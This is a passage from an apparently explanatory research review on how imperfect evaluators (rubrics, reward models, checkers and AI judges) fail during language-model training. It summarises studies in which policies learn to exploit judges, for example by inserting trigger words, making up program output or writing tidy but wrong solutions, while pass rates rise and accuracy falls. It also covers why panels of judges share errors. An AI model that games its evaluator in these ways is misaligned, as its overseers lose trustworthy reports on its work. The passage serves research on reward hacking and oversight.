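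In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a similar step into a self-training loop in which a model writes both the tasks and the rubrics. An adversary writes an answer that is as useless as possible while scoring well, and the same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the adversary's by at least 0.20, the model revises the rubric, keeping only new criteria that favour the honest answer. Nearly 99% of the rubrics failed this test at first.

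One of their tasks concerned an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who had fallen several times. The original rubric did not catch an answer that miscalculated the patient's stroke risk and recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without justification. After the revision, the average reward for the policy's answers to this task fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

A 9-billion-parameter model scored 53.3 on a set of clinicians' questions after training on the revised rubrics, compared with 42.4 after training on unrevised ones. Most of the gain came from another part of the method, which rewrites the instructions for producing tasks and rubrics during training. With that part alone, the model scored 50.6, so the adversary added 2.7 points.

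After the first repair during training, the adversary still found a new way to exploit the rubric in 247 of 293 cases. Dai and colleagues see this as useful because each exploit gives the next revision a target, and the repairs did shrink the adversary's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01. But the repaired rubrics still fall far short of rejecting every wrong answer. The honest answer may also be wrong, and if it shares a false claim with the adversary's answer, a criterion against that claim will fail the test for being kept.

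Dai and colleagues also had a language model classify 12,147 cases from training in which the rubric gave the highest score to an answer that a judge without the rubric considered worse. In a third of them, the winning answer contained something wrong or unsafe that no criterion penalised. A judge could apply a general criterion against false statements only if it knew which statements were false, and the rubric was meant to supply that knowledge. Another 29% of the cases depended on ambiguous wording. In 14%, the rubric's answer key was wrong, was out of date, or required one of several defensible conventions, so a correct answer lost points. A more careful judge would not help in those cases, because it would apply the faulty key more consistently.

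## What training does to an evaluator's errors

In the rubric experiments, most of the new marks that the weak judge gave late in training were undeserved. The judge was the same throughout, but training had shifted the answers towards whatever it accepted. The argument's second premise is that an evaluator's acceptance remains evidence of correctness under this pressure, and researchers disagree about how much error an evaluator can have before the premise fails.

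### Overoptimization curves

Tracking the true quality of a policy's answers throughout training would take a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and recorded the gold score throughout.

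The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell while the proxy's score kept rising. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, and the gold score starts at zero. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves with distance and $\beta$ is how fast the improvement wears off. This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

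With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-N curve peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Best-of-N sampling has a KL divergence of $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, so 4 nats corresponds to choosing among about 148 answers. At $d = 4$, choosing the highest-scoring of about 24 million answers would do no better than choosing one at random. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000.

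Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the peak came later and higher. More training data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would, and did not measurably raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

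More recent work puts a limit on what extra data can buy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They also proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$ is at most roughly

$$\sigma_R\,\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln M\}}$$

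where $\sigma_R$ is the spread of true rewards among answers. A formula of this shape fitted their experiments closely. Once $K$ passes $\ln M$, moving the policy further cannot raise the bound and risks overoptimization. Going from 300,000 comparisons, their largest dataset, to 30 million raises $\ln M$ from 12.6 to 17.2, and the bound by only about 17%. The proof assumes that a comparison carries no information about answers outside it, whereas real reward models do generalise from one answer to similar ones.

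Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits direct alignment methods, which include DPO. The paper measured quality by win rate, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

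All these curves measure the gap between an evaluator and whatever labelled its training data. Gao and colleagues' gold model stands in for human raters, so their results leave out the raters' own mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people judged the outputs, and their approval rose without any gain in correctness. A real reward model both departs from its raters' judgments and learns their mistakes.

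### Why the gold score falls

Noise in the reward model explains only part of the curve. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then choosing answers with high proxy scores selects partly for quality and partly for luck. Each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

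points of gold score. With equal variances, that is half a point. The fraction is never negative, so noise of this kind makes the proxy too optimistic but can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

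A low average error doesn't protect against this, as the earlier example of a rare phrase that always wins acceptance showed. If one answer in 10,000 is wrong and contains such a phrase, moving the policy to give only answers of that kind takes a KL divergence of $\ln 10{,}000$, about 9.2 nats, slightly less than the largest best-of-N selections Gao and colleagues used. A strict limit on KL divergence would prevent the move. A KL penalty only subtracts from the reward, so the policy will still move if the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

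In some cases, a model can exploit an evaluator's errors while incurring almost no KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into true quality plus an error and examines when a KL penalty keeps the error under control. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The result depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rare more slowly than any exponential curve.

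For instance, suppose errors above 1,000 points occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers gains at least about a point of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. If errors above a million points occur once in $10^{18}$ answers, producing them once in a million also gains about a point, with a KL divergence of less than 0.00003 nats. So the policy's average reward can rise by any amount while its KL divergence stays close to zero and nearly all its answers stay the same.

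Kwa and colleagues found no sign of this in practice. They examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of token sequences, and most of the distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search couldn't cover every sequence, but rewards limited to the range 0 to 1, such as those from a checker or a normalised rubric, can't have heavy tails.

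The same paper also proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the policy better without limit. But Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that real errors aren't independent of quality.

Even errors that average zero can cause problems. In one example, an evaluator scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones. As the score required for selection rises, more of the selected answers are middling ones that scored too high by chance. In the limit, the selected answers are no better on average than those of the starting policy. The effect of an evaluator's errors therefore depends on which answers they affect as well as on their size.

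### Random errors

The dispute about tolerable error concerns evaluators that accept or reject. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether mistakes merely slow training or change where it ends. Their model follows a single prompt under GRPO. Let $w$ be the share of the policy's answers that are wrong, $t$ the evaluator's true-positive rate and $f$ its false-positive rate. The evaluator then accepts a share $q = (1-w)\,t + w f$ of all answers, and its 0-or-1 rewards have standard deviation $s = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the average advantages are

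$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{t-q}{s}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{f-q}{s}, \qquad A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{t-f}{s} = \frac{J}{s}$$

where $J$ is Youden's J.

The next step is to see how this gap moves the policy. Write $w = \sigma(z)$, so that one number $z$ controls the share of wrong answers. On average, an update with learning rate $\eta$ changes $z$ by $\eta\,w(1-w)$ times the advantage of wrong answers over right ones, which is $-J/s$. A small change in $z$ then changes $w$ by $w(1-w)$ times as much. With $\tau$ for training time, the two together give

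$$\frac{dw}{d\tau} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Everything on the right of the equation apart from $J$ is positive as long as the policy gives some right and some wrong answers. The share of wrong answers therefore falls towards zero if $J$ is above zero, however small $J$ is, and rises towards one if $J$ is below zero. Noise that leaves $J$ above zero only slows the fall. For example, an evaluator with $t = 0.75$ and $f = 0.25$ has a $J$ of 0.5, and when half the answers are wrong, it removes wrong answers half as fast as a perfect evaluator. If every answer is wrong, $w$ stays at 1 even with a perfect evaluator, because there are no right answers to reinforce.

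To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
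| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed at the boundary the equation predicts, and a J only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The two rows with a J of 0.3 also fit the equation. With 12.8% of answers right, $s$ is about 0.19 for the evaluator that wrongly rejects and 0.44 for the one that wrongly accepts, so the model should at first learn more than twice as fast from the former. But the runs lasted only 1,410 steps, and the noisy ones were still behind at the end, so the results support the claim about direction better than the claim that all evaluators with a positive J lead to the same final accuracy.

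Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found even more tolerance of evaluator errors. They trained Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and measured the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems. In their main form of noise, the evaluator inverted, with a given probability, every test result for all 16 answers to a prompt, so that the worst answer looked best.

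| Groups inverted | Late score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 89.0% | – |
| 20% | 88.4% | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 87.0% | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 80.6% | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

With 30% of groups inverted, the loss was about two points, though the interval allows for four. The loss was small because the average signal still pointed in the right direction. Inverting a group reverses all its advantages, which left 70% minus 30%, or 40%, of the clean signal. The evaluator also drew new groups to invert each time a prompt was repeated, so the policy had no persistent error to exploit.

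Noise in the results of individual answers lowered the best score more than noise applied to whole groups. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4% when the evaluator inverted the results of single answers, and to 89.1% when it inverted whole groups. Inverting one answer's result changes that answer's rank within its group, and these changes don't simply cancel out. Most of these comparisons have only one or two runs per setting.

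The results were much less encouraging when Plesner and colleagues used AI judges, which had to predict, without running the code, whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% early in training and ended at 65.2%, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Training with the smaller judge still improved the policy, which had started at 48.7%. That judge recognised more than 90% of correct results, so it wasn't too strict. It had lower precision than the larger judge, but each judge assessed a different policy and had only one run, so the experiment doesn't show which property of the judge caused the difference.

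### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Random flips occur at the same rates whatever the policy writes. Rad and colleagues tested only fixed rates, though they note that J may change as the policy and the evaluator develop, and that their equation gives the direction only at a given moment. A judge that overrates answers with certain words or layouts has no fixed error rate, because the policy can learn to use them more often.

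In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always check correctly. They planted a different flaw in the checker for each run, trained two models for 500 steps, and measured how often the models were right on new sums.

| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
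| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts anything within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors and the systematic rejections did little harm. When a checker rejects one format, the policy learns to use another, and the rejections stop. The models adapted even when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One learned to answer in Chinese, and the other to add repeated English words that interfered with the language detector.

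Systematic acceptances did far more harm, and their effect depended heavily on which word the checker wrongly accepted. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then mostly did the sum correctly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly all of them earned the full reward. The advantages within each group were then zero, which left no signal for further improvement, and the model's accuracy plateaued.

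The model included the word "python" by writing a short program in place of a normal solution. It couldn't run the program, and it made up the output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave −33.0534. Each such answer earned the full reward, while a careful solution without the word earned nothing if it contained a mistake. Training therefore replaced the working method with a useless one, and accuracy fell below its starting level.

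Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have had under a perfect checker. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the others. They tried 51 three-token phrases as triggers, each in its own run on OLMo3-7B.

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
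|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that correlated with correct answers led to plateaus. Common phrases that correlated with wrong answers led to collapse, and in the run with "reason step by" the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over. Rarer phrases that correlated with wrong answers mostly did no harm, because the model stopped producing them before the reward could reinforce them.

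No error rate measured beforehand would have predicted these results. Training collapsed in some runs even though the checker's initial false-positive rate was very low. In another test, the researchers changed the checker that accepted nearby answers so that it accepted them only on one side of the right answer. This removed half of its false positives, yet the policies did worse, probably because they learned to overshoot or undershoot.

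Replacing the flawed checker with a perfect one at every tenth step brought runs that would have plateaued much closer to clean training. A run with the "python" flaw still collapsed at that rate, and needed the perfect checker at every second step. Even then, most policies kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. When "python" triggered the flaw only half the time, the models never learned to exploit it.

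These experiments used small models doing arithmetic, with flaws the researchers had planted in the checker. The main results also held for a 32-billion-parameter model. But an instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" in the first place trained normally despite the flaw involving that word, so whether a flaw matters depends on the model being trained as well as the checker.

### How a rare mistake can take over

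A small example shows that Rad and colleagues' equation is compatible with Egashira and colleagues' collapses. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and the evaluator accepts 90% of them. Another 49.9% of the answers are wrong in ordinary ways, and it accepts 10% of those. The last 0.1% follow a wrong pattern that it always accepts. The false-positive rate is then 10.2% and J is 0.80, which looks good. A test on 1,000 wrong answers would include only about two that follow the pattern.

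Now let training reweight the answers exponentially, which is the form that GRPO takes in Rad and colleagues' model when a KL term restrains each step. Each step multiplies the probability of an answer by $e^{\eta a}$, where $a$ is how often the evaluator accepts answers of that kind, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Let $T$ be the learning rate times the number of steps. The ratio of the rare pattern to correct answers is

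$$\frac{0.001\,e^{1.0\,T}}{0.5\,e^{0.9\,T}} = 0.002\,e^{0.1\,T}$$

which reaches 1 when $T = 10 \ln 500$, or about 62.

| T | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Rare pattern | J | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.80 | 50% |
| 5 | 97.9% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.66 | 89% |
| 9.2 | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00 | 90% |
| 40 | 90.2% | 0% | 9.8% | −0.10 | 91% |
| 62 | 50% | 0% | 50% | −0.10 | 95% |
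| 100 | 2.2% | 0% | 97.8% | −0.10 | 99.8% |

Accuracy first rises from 50% to over 99% as the ordinary wrong answers disappear. The rare pattern then becomes the main kind of wrong answer, which lowers J even though the evaluator treats each kind of answer exactly as before. Accuracy peaks when J reaches zero, as the theory requires, and then falls. During that fall, the share of accepted answers rises slowly from 90% to nearly 100%, so a developer who saw only that share would have no reason to stop training.

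A KL penalty that holds the policy near its starting point changes the outcome. The best policy under a penalty of weight $\beta$ has the closed form given earlier for DPO, which reweights the starting policy by $e^{a/\beta}$, so the calculation is the same with $1/\beta$ in place of $T$. The rare pattern dominates only if $\beta$ is below about 0.016. With $\beta = 0.1$, training settles at 99.4% correct, and with $\beta = 0.01$ at 2.2%. A developer who doesn't know about the pattern can't work out the safe value. Many recipes use no penalty, and both Rad et al. and Plesner et al. set it to zero in their experiments.

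The timing depends on the update rule. Without the KL term, a pattern's growth in Rad and colleagues' equations also depends on how common it already is. The rare pattern would then shrink at first, while correct answers took over, and would need far longer to come back. If the policy writes 16 answers per prompt, the pattern would also appear in fewer than 2% of these groups of 16. This agrees with the runs in which rarer harmful phrases died out. A rare flaw may thus go unexploited by chance through an ordinary training run, but longer runs or more samples per prompt make that less likely.

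The example also shows why completeness matters. The rare pattern takes over only because the evaluator accepts it more often than it accepts correct answers. If the evaluator accepted every correct answer, the ratio would stay at 1 to 500, and accuracy would end up at 99.8%. Much the same would happen if the 10% of correct answers that are rejected all shared some format, because the policy would switch to a format that the evaluator always accepts. The danger comes from combining a systematic false positive with random false negatives, because the policy can then avoid rejection only by producing the false positive. An AI judge has this combination if it accepts good answers inconsistently but reliably accepts answers that use some trick.

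### Rising accuracy under an uninformative evaluator

A rise in accuracy on held-out problems is weaker evidence than it looks that the evaluator told right from wrong. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found, according to Plesner and colleagues, that Qwen models can improve at mathematics while training on incorrect reward signals. Zhu and Kang replied in 2026 that noise does hurt performance. According to Egashira and colleagues' summary of that reply, training collapsed when the reference answers were random, but still brought some gains, though smaller ones, when they were another model's mistakes.

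A model can become more accurate without any information about which answers are correct, for example by becoming less random. Before any training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% of Egashira and colleagues' sums right at the normal sampling temperature and 53.3% at a lower temperature, which favours the most likely tokens. Any training that makes the model give its most likely answers more often could bring a similar improvement, whatever the evaluator rewards.

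A policy can also improve by learning the format. In Plesner and colleagues' runs with half of all groups inverted, the test results carried no information on average, yet the policy's best scores averaged 59.9%, up from 48.7% before training. The researchers added no noise to the penalty for answers without a code block, and early answers often ran out of space before giving any code, so learning to finish an answer may well explain the gain. Late in training, the average had fallen to 35.5%, with large differences between runs.

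Crediting a gain to the evaluator requires comparing the trained policy with a policy trained on random rewards and with the original model at a lower temperature. These comparisons matter most for small gains on models that already know much of the material. They matter less for a gain like OLMo3-7B's, from 16% to 94% under a perfect checker, because lowering the temperature raised that model only to 28%.

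### Policies that anticipate the evaluator

In all these experiments, policies found an evaluator's weaknesses by trial and error. A policy happened to produce a trigger, earned a reward and then produced the trigger more often. Gao and colleagues distinguish this from a policy that actively manipulates its evaluator. They thought their 2022 models were too weak to do that, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. A policy that can work out what an evaluator rewards doesn't need to stumble on a rare pattern first, so the pattern's low starting probability would offer much less protection.

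## Errors that the judge and the model share

If a model and its evaluator make the same mistakes, the evaluator can approve wrong answers even when the model hasn't learned to exploit its weaknesses. A model that writes 1,682 for 47 × 36 may get the same wrong product when it checks the answer as a judge. The argument's third premise is that the evaluator does not share so many of the model's mistakes that it misses most of them. Developers try to ensure this by using a judge from another company or by combining several judges. The benefit of either measure depends on how independent the errors are.

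### What independence is worth

Two judges' errors are independent if one judge accepting a wrong answer doesn't change the probability that the other accepts it. Suppose each judge accepts 30% of wrong answers, and a developer keeps only the answers that both accept. If the errors are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of wrong answers get through. If both judges accept the same wrong answers, 30% get through, the same as with one judge.

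Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between. With false-positive rates $f_1$ and $f_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the two judges' errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$f_1 f_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}$$

The joint rate can never exceed the smaller of the two rates. For the two judges above, it is 0.09 + 0.21ρ, so a modest correlation of 0.3 raises it from 9% to about 15%.

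The formula also applies to a model and its judge if $f_1$ is the share of false claims that the model would assert. If both rates are 30% and the correlation is 0.3, the model would assert 30 of every 100 false claims, and the judge would accept about 15 of those 30. The judge therefore misses about half of this model's errors, although a test on false claims in general would show a false-positive rate of 30%.

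Gorbett and colleagues measured how much models' errors overlap by having 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims. They took each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no output and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. When outputs and probes were set to accept claims equally often, two models' outputs both accepted 13.3% of false claims, while two probes both accepted 9.1%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors, so the probes did better only because each was more accurate. Disagreement between two probes flagged about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

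Pairing models from different families helped little. The correlation between probes fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that rate was slightly higher across families than within them. An accurate judge from the same family may therefore be better than a less accurate one from a different family.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, a judge accepts both the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that 61 is more than 72, so it must be wrong about one of them. If two judges each accept both claims, they share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but this check could prove only 2% to 11% false. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject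 the true one, because without labels those cases look the same as agreement on the truth.

### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above random choice is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but a judge is also prone to choosing those options. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs.

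Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They then had nine judges mark free-text answers to hard questions without reference answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Barring a model from judging its own answers doesn't remove this bias.

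Larger panels soon stop helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the answer. If $k$ judges have an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

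independent ones. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset the best member won by 6.5 points. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

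Competition mathematics has more definite answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including the strongest public models of mid-2026, on problems from MATH-500. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations between the models had predicted 2.3%.

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the judges on a panel fail together. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of wrong answer and two panels of three judges.

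| Kind of wrong answer | Accepted in panel A by | Accepted in panel B by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all three judges | nobody |
| 2 | judge 1 only | judges 1 and 2 |
| 3 | judge 2 only | judges 1 and 3 |
| 4 | judge 3 only | judges 2 and 3 |

In both panels, each judge accepts half of all wrong answers and each pair jointly accepts a quarter, as independent judges would. But if an answer passes only when all three judges accept it, a quarter of wrong answers pass in panel A and none pass in panel B. A developer who checked only pairs of judges would think the panels equally safe.

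A judge that works differently from the model may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models and a cheaper kind of rubric judge make correlated errors. Its data weren't enough to distinguish between possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading and conventions that the rubrics left unstated.

Independent errors are easier to get when models solve a problem themselves than when they grade an existing solution. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) had four models from different families each solve a problem once without seeing any candidate answer, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 candidates from one generator. This method picked a correct candidate on 56.7% of 30 AIME 2024 problems, which was every problem that had one. The rate was 30.0% when the generator scored its own candidates and 36.7%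 by majority vote among the candidates. Some of the advantage may come from some of the four models being better at the problems, though Liu also found an advantage over repeated samples from one model when accuracy was matched.

The method works because there are many ways to get a competition problem wrong, and four models agree on a wrong answer only if they all make the same mistake. If all four fail on 20% of problems, and each failing model has an even chance of making the most common mistake, they agree on it in 0.2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1.25% of cases. Liu found no unanimous errors on the AIME problems and a rate of 3.0% on graduate-level science questions. The rate reached 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, whose questions offer up to ten options, because a short list of options makes wrong answers more likely to coincide.

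### Judges that favour their own answers

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues linked models' preference for their own news summaries to an ability to recognise them. But a good model should often prefer its own answers because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores with separate "gold" judgments of quality. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues used mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check which answer was right.

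Much of the preference was deserved. The researchers looked at pairs of mathematics answers in which exactly one was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 95 of 100 pairs, and it prefers its own answer in all of those and in four of the other five. Then about 96% of its preferences for its own answer are correct, but it has caught only one of its five errors. For training, the share of errors caught matters most. Stronger models tended to make fewer errors but to prefer their own answer more often when it was wrong, although long reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency.

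In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges' self-preference depends on authorship. On questions where a judge had given an inferior answer, they replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer and repeated the comparison. The judges chose these replacements nearly as often, which accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference. In a rerun of the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries more than its own. Some bias remained for larger models. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answers 54% of the time, 20 points more often than it preferred the replacements, though this result comes from only 20 problems.

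This mostly clears the judges of favouritism, but it does little to support the third premise. The judges tended to accept wrong answers to questions they had got wrong themselves, whoever wrote the answers. A model that grades itself will therefore judge least accurately on the questions it tends to get wrong, where it most needs correction.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Hiding which model wrote the answers removed only about 8% of this bias, and answers from the judge's model family benefited about as much as its own. A shared style, or a shared preference for certain kinds of evidence, may explain this even if the judge doesn't recognize who wrote the answers.

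### Self-training with a hidden answer key

These studies test judges on answers from models that were not trained against those judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own judgments for two rounds. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics questions from GSM8K, then judged each answer without a reference. Zhou used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A program checked the final answers against an answer key, but its results were never used in a prompt or a reward.

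Zhou also told the model to return its answer in a fixed format without its usual reasoning. This held accuracy near 20%, which left many errors for the judge to catch. On the full test set of 1,319 questions, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy fell from 20.9% to 20.2%. The new wrong answers were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, and they were not longer than the old ones.

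Other judges then marked the same answers. The table shows results from one of three training runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After | Youden's J after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% | 0.09 |

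The strict three-family panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run and an average of 65% across the three runs. Correlation between the judges explains only a small part of this, because three independent judges with the final rates in the table would still jointly accept about 47% of wrong answers (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Training against one judge also raised the error rates of all the others, which is the larger problem. Of 255 wrong answers that all three judges newly accepted, 117 replaced answers that none of them had accepted before.

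With the panel inside the training loop, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that they unanimously accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

As a control, Zhou kept the algorithm and data the same but rewarded a match with the reference answer. The gap between pass rate and accuracy then moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by about three points, so the judge's reward caused the inflation. But when Gemma-3-12B served as both policy and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

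### The ceiling on the gap

A short derivation shows how far a pass rate can drift from accuracy. Let $p$ be the policy's accuracy, and $t$ and $f$ the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. The judge passes a share $q$ of all answers, made up of correct and wrong ones:

$$q = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

Subtracting $p$ from both sides gives the gap:

$$q - p = (1-p)\,f - p\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-p$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, when it equals the policy's error rate. With a policy accuracy of 0.21, the gap could be at most 0.79, and the measured gap was 0.735.

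The bound only restates that a pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it limits how large the inflation can be but doesn't predict how large it will be. When Zhou let the model reason normally, accuracy started at 84%, which lowered the bound to 0.16, and the gap after training was 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy was 89% and the judge slightly underrated the model.

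A judge can be unsound even when the gap is small. In the run with normal reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but there were fewer wrong answers to accept. Developers usually want to train on problems that a model can't yet solve reliably. Accuracy on those problems is low, so the ceiling on the gap is high again.

### Committing to an answer first

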